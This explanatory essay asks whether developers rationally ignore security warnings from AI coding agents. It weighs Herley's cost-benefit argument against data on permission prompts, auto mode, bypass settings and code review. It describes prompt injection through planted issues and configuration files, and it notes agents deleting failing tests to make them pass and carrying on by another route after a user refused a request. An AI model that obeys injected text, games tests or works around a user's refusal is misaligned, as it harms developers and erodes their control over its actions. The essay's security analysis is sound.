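# Are Developers Right to Ignore Security Warnings About Language Model Tools?

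## The security warnings that come with language model tools

Language model tools help developers write, change or run code. They are built on large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and code and generate new text in response to requests. Security organisations and the companies that sell these tools warn developers to review the code they produce, check the permissions they request and limit what they can access. Many developers only sometimes follow this advice, which could be careless or a sensible use of their time.

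### From code completion to coding agents

Code editors have suggested completions for half-typed lines for about thirty years. According to *Generative AI in Software Development*, by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's shared border and police databases, the turning point was a 2020 completion tool trained on 1.2 billion lines of source code. Chat interfaces followed, in which a developer describes code in ordinary language and copies the answer into a file. The newest tools are coding agents. Claude Code, now the most widely used of them, came out in early 2025.

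A coding agent is a language model tool that edits files, runs commands and calls other services by itself. *How Claude Code works*, part of the AI company Anthropic's manual for its agent, gives a small example. The developer types "fix the failing tests". Tests are short programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. The agent runs them to see which fail, reads the error messages, then finds and reads the source files involved. Then it edits the files and runs the tests again. After each step the output goes back to the model, which picks the next step, and a harder job can take dozens of steps. Once the tests pass, the developer can look over the changed lines and record them in the project's history, or ask the agent to do that as well. In a team, a colleague often reviews the change before it is merged into the main version of the software.

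The developer typed one sentence and chose none of the commands, but they ran on the developer's machine with the developer's access. Claude Code starts out with the files in one project folder, but it can also use the terminal, the window where developers type commands. Anthropic says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." On an ordinary work laptop, that access may include saved passwords, the keys to cloud accounts and every other project on the disk. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can undo a bad edit, but it saves no such copy of a remote database or a live website.

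### What can go wrong

The oldest worry is that the code models write may contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. For example, a login page that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database may let a stranger read every customer record. Human programmers write vulnerabilities too, and models learned from their code. But OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, lists failures more specific to models. A model may recommend an old version of a package (ready-made code that other programs build on) because that version was current when the model's training ended, and researchers may since have found a vulnerability in it. It may also recommend a package that does not exist. Attackers watch for these invented names and publish malicious packages under them. An agent told to fix failing tests can delete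 the tests instead.

An agent can also do harm while producing good code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the finished product. They therefore treat code review and the approval of actions as two separate checks. Reading the changed lines, however carefully, won't show a developer that the agent emptied a folder. Such harm can happen by accident, if the agent misunderstands the task or puts the wrong folder name in a deletion command.

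In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to make a model follow the attacker's instructions by placing them in material that the model reads. This works because the model receives the developer's request and whatever it looks up as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell an order from a quotation. Michael and Roesner (2026) write in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". In OWASP's example, an attacker hides instructions in an issue, which is a bug report or request that anybody can file on many public projects. A developer who has noticed nothing odd tells the agent to "fix issue #123". The agent reads the hidden instructions along with the description of the bug, and may act on both.

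Review comments, error messages, release notes and web pages can also carry an injection. Many agents read configuration files at the start of every session, and an instruction planted in one of those files keeps working until someone finds it. OWASP says a hijacked agent with full permissions could do about as much damage as a hijacked workstation.

### Four kinds of warning

A security warning, in the strict sense, is a message that appears when a developer is making a particular decision, whereas security advice comes beforehand. Developers who use language model tools see three kinds of warnings: permission prompts, alerts from code scanners, and cautionary names or notices on risky settings.

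The OWASP cheat sheet is a good example of security advice. It consists of a dozen or more lists of things to do and not to do, and it often uses the words "every" and "all". OWASP advises developers to check a package's page, download count, age and maintainer's record before installing it on an AI tool's suggestion. It also wants a person to review each file in an agent's change individually, examine any test the agent altered, and treat everything in a project's issues, comments and documentation as untrusted. Under its rules, a human must review and approve AI-generated code before release, and the developer who accepts the code is responsible for it afterwards. Vendor manuals contain milder advice of the same type. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, for example, advises developers not to replace their own review of sensitive operations with Claude Code's automatic checks.

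A permission prompt is a coding agent's request that the user approve or refuse one action before it runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. On the failing-tests job, a one-line fix could take three prompts (run the tests, change the file, run the tests again), though a developer can approve a trusted command in advance. To answer a prompt properly, the developer has to understand the command, work out what it would do on their machine and decide whether the task needs it. Yet even among the careful code reviewers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 61% often approve some type of action without a close look.

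Some users now see far fewer prompts. Recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Code start interactive sessions in "auto mode" by default. In this mode, a second model reviews most of the agent's actions instead of the developer and blocks those that go beyond the request or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in the early summer of 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could do little to inspect or control. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that a permission setting covered, and they found no way to turn this off. In its agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for the browser.

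Code scanners are programs that search software for known problems, and they raise alerts regardless of who or what wrote the code. One of them, `npm audit`, compares the packages that a JavaScript project relies on with a public list of known vulnerabilities and reports each match. OWASP asks developers to run it, or its equivalents for other programming languages, on every list of packages that an AI tool produces, and to set up their automated builds to stop when there is a known vulnerability. After an alert, somebody has to find out whether the program uses the flawed part of the package, and then upgrade the package, replace it or dismiss the alert. If the program never uses the flawed part, the alert is a false alarm, but it looks much like a real one until somebody has checked.

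Other warnings are part of a setting's name. The option `--dangerously-skip-permissions` puts Claude Code in bypass mode, in which the agent runs without permission prompts. One of the program's menus labels the same choice "BYPASS PERMISSIONS", followed by "no further prompts". On its engineering blog, Anthropic calls the option "unsafe in most situations". In the manual, it tells developers to use bypass mode only under isolation, which means running an agent where it can reach only chosen files, networks and credentials, for instance inside a virtual machine. Bypass mode still prompts before dangerous deletion commands, unless the user switches that off too. A developer who heeds the name therefore either leaves the setting alone or isolates the agent first. If OWASP is right that automatic approval with the developer's full permissions is common, many developers do neither.

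Auto mode's warning is less prominent. The first time a terminal session starts in auto mode by default, Claude Code shows a single notice with a link to the manual. Developers have to follow that link to read Anthropic's statement that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety".

Some developers also build a language model into a product of their own, such as a support chatbot. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* covers a kit for building the machinery of Claude Code into another company's application. Here the warnings concern customers' data more than the developer's laptop, and a prompt injection may come from any member of the public. Often no developer is present to answer an approval prompt. By default, recent versions of the kit refuse any action that needs approval unless the developer has written a rule or a piece of code that allows it. This means the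 developer decides in advance for users who never see the prompt.

### How many developers use agents

Wu and colleagues begin with a comparison from Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys its users every year. It found that 31% used AI agents in 2025, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. The follow-up had 1,100 respondents, some of them executives, researchers and students, and the question covered any use of agents at work, "development or otherwise". Most of the growth was in daily use, which rose from 14% to 37%. Most users said they limited their agents, with 63% rarely or never letting one run entirely on autopilot and 60% blocking agents from making system changes without approval.

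Newer figures are higher. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people answered the full survey, and that 66% of those who use AI say they use coding agents. Of the respondents who use coding assistants or agents, 73% do so every day. Only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live ones customers depend on, so a good deal of agent work happens where the most expensive accidents are less likely.

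The 66% is a share of AI users, not of all respondents, so it does not continue the earlier series. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also cautions that respondents to the Stack Overflow surveys choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on the company's site, blog or mailing list, and that the company reworded its main question about AI use in 2026.

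JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives the highest estimate. Between May and July 2026, 90% of the more than 15,000 professional developers it surveyed used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Claude Code alone had reached 39%, up from 18% in January. JetBrains sells coding agents, so it has an interest in a large number, but it sets quotas by region and reweights the answers to match the world's developers, which Stack Overflow cannot do with its self-selected sample. Some of the gap between 59% and 90% must come from who answered, since JetBrains counted only people who code as part of certain technical jobs, and some may be real growth after April. The JetBrains figure is probably more accurate for professional developers.

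Either way, these warnings now reach most professional developers, many of them daily. In the 2026 survey, the largest group of respondents, 48%, said they trust what AI tools produce when they can easily verify it (Stack Overflow, 2026). Ease matters because every caution described above takes some of a developer's time, and on any given occasion the harm it guards against will probably not happen. When it does happen, the harm can far outweigh the time saved, and it may fall on someone other than the developer. When is it reasonable, then, to ignore these warnings?

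## The argument that ignoring security advice is rational

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that ordinary internet users who ignore security advice are behaving sensibly, because following it would cost them more than the attacks do. He was writing about passwords, fake bank websites and browser warnings, so none of his figures apply to coding agents, but his way of comparing costs does, with some changes.

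Many security professionals at the time thought users ignored security advice because they were lazy. Researchers who studied how people use security software were more sympathetic, and wanted easier tools and better education. Herley thought users rejected the advice because following it was more trouble than it was worth.

### Daily effort against rare harm

Everyone who follows security advice spends effort on it, often every day, while the attack it guards against harms only the few who fall for it, and usually only once. To compare the two, Herley spreads the victims' losses over all users. Suppose each victim of an attack loses H, and the advice lowers the fraction of users who fall victim each year by Δp. The average user then gains Δp × H a year. The advice helps users as a group only if the average user's effort in following it for a year is worth less than that gain. Herley complains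 that people who give advice usually check only whether it lowers the risk at all.

His first example is an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clean up. That averages six minutes a year per user, or 0.98 seconds a day. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would waste users' time if it took more than 0.98 seconds a day to follow.

Herley then did the same calculation for phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to collect people's passwords. The standard advice was to read the web address before logging in. He took an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and again assumed that each victim spent 10 hours clearing up, which averages 2.22 minutes a year per user. Reading addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. If the time of 180 million online adults is valued at twice the American minimum wage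 of the day, following the advice would cost $15.9 billion a year, while the victims' lost time would cost $96 million.

The comparison favors the advice because it assumes that reading addresses stops all phishing. If it only halved the risk, the benefit would drop to 1.11 minutes a year and the ratio would double. Herley mistakenly allows 0.36 seconds a day for hypothetical advice that cuts the risk by 50%. That is the limit for advice that eliminates the risk, and the limit for a 50% cut is 0.18 seconds.

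Herley argues that experts and users see the same threat differently because experts describe the worst-case harm, while users experience the average. The two differ by a factor of 1/p, where p is the share of users who fall victim each year. For phishing, that factor is about 270, so a warning about ten lost hours is accurate for one user in 270 that year, and the other 269 notice nothing.

He called the effort an "externality", meaning a burden that attackers impose on others but neither bear nor profit from. For example, one spam campaign of 350 million messages brought in $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, the recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about ten times the spammer's sales. For developers' tools, the externality that matters is the effort cost, the time and attention spent heeding a warning.

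### Warnings that never catch anything

Following security advice tends to take more effort over time. Early phishing sites had numeric addresses, so experts told users to distrust them. Phishers then switched to misspelled company names, with a numeral 1 in place of a letter l, and later to long addresses that began with the real company's name and ended with their own. Each change required another rule, and the rules had exceptions because honest companies also use odd addresses. Herley describes a similar problem with passwords. A typical user had 25 accounts and between six and seven passwords, so obeying the rule against reuse meant remembering almost four times as many. Even the strongest password doesn't protect a user who types it into a fake site.

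Certificate errors are Herley's most extreme case, and the closest to the warnings developers see. A certificate lets a browser check that a website belongs to the organisation it appears to belong to. If the certificate has expired or carries another name, the browser warns that somebody may be intercepting the connection. As far as he could tell, certificate errors had never protected anyone from an attack. Almost every such warning came from a legitimate site with a badly maintained certificate. Most phishing sites had no certificate, which browsers did not warn about. He concluded that approximately 100% of these warnings were false alarms.

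Herley's claim that effectively all certificate warnings are false positives is probably a little too strong. Bruce Schneier (2009), in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*, quoted Herley's abstract on his security blog with approval, and one reader replied that a filter at work regularly set off certificate errors by intercepting the connection. The interception was real, if harmless. Herley also notes that attackers went without certificates to avoid triggering the warning, so a warning can be useful without ever catching anyone. The base rate, the share of warned-about cases that really are harmful, can therefore be close to zero partly because the warning deters attackers. A user who clicks through still loses nothing, as long as attackers believe that enough other people would stop.

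Herley also pointed out that Wells Fargo promised to cover 100% of any money thieves took from its customers' accounts online. American rules capped a customer's loss at $50 if they reported it within two days, even if they had written the PIN on the card. When the bank pays, avoiding the theft saves the customer only the time it takes to sort things out. Herley estimated that phishing took about $60 million a year from Americans. Even if customers had borne all of that loss, it would have come to 33 cents a year per person online, or less than three minutes' work at the minimum wage.

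Herley wrote that most security advice does some good and that the problem is the effort it takes to follow. He closed with a note that the paper is "not to be read as an encouragement" to ignore security policies or advice. *Should people follow the security advice we give them?*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, is less careful and cites Herley in answering no. Herley recommended that the people who give advice find out how often each attack succeeds, aim advice at the people most at risk, withdraw rules that no longer help, and rank the rest.

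### Where the argument is weak

For weak passwords and several other threats, Herley had no figure for p, so he relied on users' behaviour to judge whether the advice was worth following: "If observed user behavior forms the scales, then the decision has been unambiguous." This is the weakest step in the paper, because people also ignore advice when they haven't heard of the threat, misjudge it, or put off acting. Many people don't save for retirement, but few economists would take that as proof that saving is a bad deal. One of Schneier's readers called the argument circular. Another replied that Herley takes it as given that users ignore advice and tries to explain why. The reply is fair, but an explanation needs support from something other than the behaviour it explains. Herley has such support for phishing, where he did the calculation, but much less for passwords.

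In *More is Not the Answer* (2016), Herley granted that users may be wrong, and that the true benefit of a security measure may exceed its true cost. But if nobody can force users to adopt it, he argued, their judgement is "the final court of appeal", and anyone who wants more of their effort has to prove that it is worthwhile. This claim is weaker than his 2009 one, because it puts the burden of proof on advice-givers but leaves open whether users are right. It also applies less well to developers than to home users, since an employer can require a code review or switch off a risky setting for everyone.

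Herley (2016) observes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break-in shows that a system is insecure, but going without one doesn't show that it is secure. The claim "you must do X to be secure" therefore can't be refuted, because that would require showing that a system is secure without X. New evidence can thus add a security measure to the list but never remove one. Herley mentions that he had used a six-letter lowercase password at a big online shop for 15 years without trouble. This doesn't refute the claim that a stronger password is necessary, because the theft may not have happened yet.

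His proof also suggests a solution, which is to give claims a time limit. For example, "Developers who review generated code will release fewer vulnerabilities this year than those who don't" could be proved false. In 2009 he was already asking for evidence that people who follow security advice fare better than people who ignore it, and by enough to justify the effort. In Dark Reading's *End Users Buck Security Advice For Economic Reasons* he compared security advice with advice on drink-driving, where the people who tell others not to drive after six beers have data to support them.

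Schneier's readers also objected that the observed harm rate understates what the advice is worth. Phishing catches 0.37% of users while some people already read addresses, and the rate would go up if they all stopped. One critic called Herley's reasoning a bean-counter's fallacy. Defenders replied that hardly anyone reads addresses, and that even if half of users did, the advice would still take 82 times as much time as it saved. The arithmetic supports the defenders. If being caught means a 10-hour loss, a minute a day spent reading addresses would have to cut the average user's yearly chance of being caught by 61 percentage points to break even. It is hard to believe that phishing would catch most people if they stopped reading addresses. The criticism is stronger where many people follow the advice and attackers would notice if they stopped.

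The minute a day is a weaker point because Herley only supposed it, and the figure of 164 depends on it. The same critic said that he needed to read an address closely only once every three or four months, and for much less than a minute, because he deleted most suspicious mail unopened. If he makes four 15-second checks a year, he spends one minute on them, less than half of the 2.22 minutes that the average user loses to phishing. Reading addresses is therefore worth his time as long as it removes about half the risk. The result differs from Herley's because he checks only when something has already made him suspicious. Checking at the right moment can be worthwhile even if checking everything is a waste of time.

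Herley's way of pricing time is open to question too. He adds up seconds from 180 million people and values the total like paid work, so an hour of everyone's time becomes $2.6 billion. He does the same in *More is Not the Answer*, where two billion people who each spend five seconds a day typing passwords use up 1,389 working years every day. But almost nobody can sell a spare five seconds, and a person may not notice losing them. Herley does not answer this objection directly, and his closest argument is that websites and advertisers already compete for every moment of attention, so people have no idle attention to give to security. The phishing comparison does not depend on wages because it compares time with time, though a minute checking the address bar is surely less unpleasant than a minute on the phone to the bank's fraud department. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks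 How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, he said that the harm of cybercrime lies mostly in time, effort and other losses that nobody measures in money. That makes H larger than the thieves' takings and harder to estimate.

Averaging over 180 million people also obscures the fact that the advice is well worth following for some of them, who have far more to lose or are far more likely to lose it. Herley agrees about people with more to lose. Browsers show the same warnings to someone checking the news and someone running a power plant, and he thinks security experts lack good tools for deciding which precautions low-value accounts don't need. There is now some evidence about people who are more likely to be harmed. In *Who Is At Risk?*, Heung, Weizenegger and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,001 American adults. Nearly half described themselves as short of resources,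 and those people were more likely to report having suffered four common kinds of attack, though this correlation doesn't show that a lack of resources caused the attacks.

Overall rates also look higher than Herley's figure for phishing. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 9,397 American adults about six kinds of online scam or attack, and 32% had experienced at least one in the past year. The two rates measure different things, since Pew's includes fraudulent card charges, which a bank may settle in one phone call. But even if every case took 10 hours to clear up, the average would be about 32 seconds a day per adult, and no single habit prevents all six. Herley later helped run a survey of 11,953 Americans to find out how common cybercrime is, what it costs and whether some groups suffer more. The abstract of the resulting paper, Breen, Herley and Redmiles's *A Large-Scale Measurement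 of Cybercrime Against Individuals* (2022), opens with "We know surprisingly little", 13 years after he made a comparison that depended on such data.

### An experiment with known risks

All of this leaves open whether people weigh costs against risks, as Herley's explanation requires. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested this in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* by telling people the exact risk and observing their choices. The title refers to an old joke among security people that users offered a choice between dancing pigs and security will pick the pigs every time.

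They recruited 150 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each of them an account at a simulated bank for five days. Some recruits started with $1 and earned another dollar each day they logged in, up to $5. The others started with $5 and had to log in every day to keep it. Every evening a program used random numbers to choose which accounts to "hack" and emptied them. The recruits knew that the hacking was artificial, but they kept whatever real money remained in their accounts at the end.

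Before the first login, the researchers told each person their chance of being hacked, which was 1%, 20% or 50%. They then offered two-factor login, which required a texted code as well as the password, and told each person whether it would block 50% or 90% of attacks. Five days after the first round ended, they invited everyone back for a second round with a new account and newly assigned risks. Of the 150 recruits, 125 finished the first round and 107 the second.

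The researchers judged whether a choice was optimal by comparing the cost of two-factor login with its expected savings. The cost was the time it took, valued at $4.97 an hour, their estimate of the average wage on the site. They assumed that people who declined it would have needed twice the average time of those who accepted. The expected savings were the chance of being hacked, times the share of attacks blocked, times $5. At a 1% risk with 50% protection, that is 2.5 cents, or 18 seconds of work at that wage. At a 50% risk with 90% protection, it is $2.25, or 27 minutes. Declining was therefore always optimal at the lowest risk, and accepting was always optimal at the highest.

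| Setting | Optimal choices, round one | Optimal choices, round two |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 33% | 46% |
| In between | 48% | 58% |
| Highest risk | 63% | 75% |
| Everyone | 48% | 58% |

Redmiles and colleagues read these figures as a sign of bounded rationality, meaning that people consider some but not all of the relevant facts. They also report that people chose better when the risk was higher. However, the first-round result is not impressive, because choosing at random between two options would score about 50%.

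The pattern by risk level is also partly a result of the scoring. If declining was always right at the lowest risk and only 33% chose optimally, then 67% of that group accepted the protection. At the highest risk, where accepting was right, 63% accepted. The similar rates fit poorly with the researchers' own statistical model of the first round, in which people who saw a higher risk were more likely to accept. In the second round, 54% accepted at the lowest risk and 75% at the highest, so the better evidence for rational choice comes from people who had already been through the first round.

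The strongest influence on the second choice was the first one. The odds of accepting were 83 times as high for people who had accepted before, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 326. The first choice alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in the second. Adding the new risks and the time people took to sign up and log in brought that to 61%. Many people faced a different risk in the second round but gave the same answer. The odds of accepting were also more than twice as high for people who started with the $5 as for those who had to earn it, although the sum at stake was the same. In *Do Users Make Rational Security Decisions?*, a poster by Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 61% of that group chose optimally in the first round and 57% in the second, so practice did not help them.

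The experiment is evidence against both simple pictures, since people neither ignored the risk nor calculated it well. In the first round, many accepted protection that was not worth their time, whereas Herley's users reject such protection. The experiment was small and short, with little money at stake, and the recruits knew p exactly, as nobody facing a real warning does. Its advantage over Herley's calculations is that Mechanical Turk workers are paid by the task and can fill spare minutes with another one, so valuing their time at a wage is easier to justify.

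Redmiles and colleagues then imagined that Mechanical Turk itself offered two-factor login, and calculated how high the yearly risk of being hacked must be for a worker to benefit from using it. The threshold depended on the worker's balance and how often they logged in, so the same measure could be worthwhile for one worker and not for another. For someone who keeps $741 in the account and logs in once a week, it was 1.5%. With daily logins it rose to 4.9%, because each login takes time. For someone who logs in daily but keeps only $52 in the account, it was 68%. Using fairly arbitrary inputs, they estimated that making everyone use two-factor login would lose $126 a week per 1,000 workers, while having only those who would benefit use it would gain $96.

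### A rule for a single warning

Herley's condition concerns advice that a whole population follows for a year. A developer facing a permission prompt has to decide about one warning, now. His Δp runs together two things that are worth separating, the chance that there is a threat and the chance that paying attention would stop it. His point about banks adds a third, the share of the loss that falls on the person deciding. Written for one warning, the condition becomes:

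**Heed the warning if c < p × d × H × s**

- c is the effort cost of heeding it.
- p is the chance that the thing it warns about is harmful.
- d is the chance that paying attention catches the harm, if there is one.
- H is the loss if nobody catches it.
- s is the share of that loss that the person deciding would bear, from 0 to 1.

Effort and loss must be in the same unit, either time or money. Because the right-hand side is a product, one very small factor can make the whole side small. If the person reading a warning cannot tell a harmful command from a harmless one, d is close to zero, and careful reading is wasted however dangerous the command may be. If the damage falls on others, s is close to zero, and ignoring the warning can be rational for the developer but bad for everybody else. Setting s to 1 gives the answer for everyone affected, and any difference between the two answers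 comes from the loss to others.

Rearranging the rule gives the break-even probability, c ÷ (d × H × s), which is the chance of harm above which a warning is worth heeding. If a check takes one minute, catches half of the harmful cases, and guards against a loss of 10 hours that falls entirely on the person checking, the break-even probability is 1 in 300. If that person bears only a tenth of the loss, it rises to 1 in 30. In Herley's phishing example, even if reading addresses always prevented phishing, spending a minute a day on it would be worthwhile only if the user would otherwise be caught on at least one day in every 600. On his figures, users were caught on about one day in 99,000.

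H is an average over all harmful cases, so rare terrible ones can dominate it. If people lose one hour in 99 of every 100 harmful cases and 1,000 hours in the other, the average is about 11 hours, though most people who have been harmed will remember losing one. The rule also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a small loss that is sure to happen, if the two have the same average. As one of Schneier's readers pointed out, people buy insurance although most of them never get their money back, and a small firm that could not survive a breach has good reason to spend more on prevention than the rule suggests.

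Heeding a warning uses up effort as well as time. Herley thought users had already used up the effort they were willing to give to security, which other researchers call the compliance budget, so they could take on new advice only by dropping old advice. Time spent on a pointless warning may then leave less attention for a serious one.

Developers will seldom know p, the probability that ignoring the warning in front of them leads to a bad outcome. But they often have a fair idea of how long a check takes and how much damage a bad outcome would do, which is enough to work out a rough break-even probability. If that is 1 in 30 and they have seen the same prompt 500 times without trouble, p is probably lower, and they don't need to know it exactly. If it is 1 in 100,000, 500 harmless prompts are almost no evidence about whether p is above or below it.

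## What it costs a developer to heed a warning

The effort, c, is easier to measure than the chance of harm. For permission prompts, it is the number of prompts multiplied by the time each takes to answer, plus the disruption to the developer's work.

### Answering permission prompts

Anthropic says in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. The company was arguing for replacing the prompts, so it had a reason to choose large numbers, but counts of tool calls, which are single actions by an agent such as reading a file or running a command, point to a similar range. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,435 tool calls in 50 working sessions from six developers, about 29 a session. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex, developers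 made more than nine requests in an average session and the agent made about 11 tool calls for each, or roughly 100 per session.

Most developers have few such sessions a day. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu et al., 2026) examined a week of records from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding tool, covering 3.2 million users and 13.5 million sessions. An average session had 43.6 tool calls, according to *87% Agent, 13% Human* (2026), an article on the same data. That makes about 37 tool calls per user per working day, and not all of them prompt the user, because agents usually read project files without asking. A hundred prompts a day is therefore too high an estimate for the average Copilot user, but plausible for someone who works with an agent all day and has approved few commands in advance.

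Two experiments timed people's answers, though neither used programming tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Those who approved or refused all 18 actions themselves took 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. For another group, a model allowed eight of the actions, and people took 120 seconds to decide on the other ten. Removing eight prompts saved only 22 seconds, which suggests that people answered the easy prompts in under three seconds each. The comparison is rough because the groups contained different people.

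In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers took longer to judge requests from an AI office assistant. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt, 23.4 seconds when the prompt gave the action's exact details, and 38.6 seconds when it also listed everything the assistant had done before. Half of the requests were harmful and the volunteers had nothing else to do, so they probably read more carefully than a developer would on the sixtieth prompt of the day. Volunteers who spent longer also approved fewer harmful requests, so c tends to rise with d, the chance that attention catches the harm.

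At five seconds each, 100 prompts take 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes a day. The experiments' figures give higher totals:

| How the developer answers | Seconds per prompt | Minutes a day for 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A quick look (assumed) | 5 | 8 |
| Everyday requests in plain language | 8 | 13 |
| Conventional prompt | 16 | 27 |
| Prompt with exact details | 23 | 39 |
| Exact details and full history | 39 | 64 |

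Some prompts take much longer to check properly than to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so a developer has to read the file to know what they are approving. Refusing can also take longer than approving. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, leaving the interviewee unsure whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

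### Interruptions

None of these studies measured how long developers take to get back to what they were doing, which could easily exceed the reading time. A developer who is watching the agent loses only the seconds it takes to answer the prompt. But some developers told METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that they often worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and a prompt interrupts that task. If the developer has left the desk, the agent waits. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic says its old default kept developers from starting a large task and walking away.

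Suppose a developer needs 30 seconds to refocus after each prompt. A hundred prompts then take another 50 minutes a day, six times as long as reading them at five seconds each. If reading the prompts catches half of the harmful actions, and the developer loses 10 hours to each one missed, a five-second check is worthwhile when more than one prompt in 3,600 is harmful. At 100 prompts a day, that is one harmful prompt every 36 working days. With the interruption included, each check takes 35 seconds and the threshold rises to about one in 514, or one harmful prompt a week.

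Anthropic reports that developers at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging) when they use auto mode. If prompts alone explained the difference, they would take up far more than eight minutes a day. But Anthropic did not assign developers to auto mode at random, and busy developers may be more likely to choose it.

### Reviewing generated code

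Reading code probably takes more of a developer's day than answering prompts. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that programmers spent about a fifth of their time with Copilot checking its suggestions, which would be an hour in a day with five hours of programming. That finding concerns short suggestions, though, and an agent may change several files before anyone reviews them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether review can keep up. It examines a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Total volume rose to 3.1 times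 its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

As this demand grew, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers wrote comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many as before without a comment. People seem to have kept to a compliance budget, giving about the same amount of careful attention when the number of requests doubled and approving the rest with little scrutiny.

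He and colleagues did not time the reading, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Developers produced about 1.5 pull requests per active day before the target and 2.9 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If a careful review of 35 lines takes 10 minutes, reading time grows in proportion to length, and developers split the reviews equally, each developer's daily reading time rises from 15 minutes to about 50. The 10 minutes is an assumption, but the 3.4-fold increase does not depend on it.

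He and colleagues also found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. They compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Part of that time is waiting, so the reviewer's work did not necessarily increase by 20%.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their review time rose by 91%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from AI developers and finds that people typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all pull requests, including those with no trace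 of AI.

Developers can also use AI to help with reviews, which reduces the effort but gives them the AI's output to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 89% checked whether comments from an AI reviewer were valid.

### Scanner alerts and risky settings

The work a scanner alert creates varies too much for a single figure to be useful. Dismissing an alert takes seconds, but checking whether it is a false alarm may take a few minutes in a small project or much longer in a large one. An upgrade can also break other code.

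Reading the warning in the name `--dangerously-skip-permissions` takes a second, but acting on it takes longer. A developer who leaves the option off may have to answer permission prompts every day, while isolating the agent takes time mostly once. If isolation takes two hours to set up and saves 30 minutes of prompts a day, the developer recovers the setup time after four days.

### How much faster AI makes developers

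Checking takes time a developer could spend producing work, so how much they lose depends on how much they can produce with AI. Studies disagree on that amount, partly because they measure different things.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them faster. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of users with non-users, but the developers chose which tasks to submit. One of them wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The tools were also much weaker than today's.

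METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One developer did none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken.

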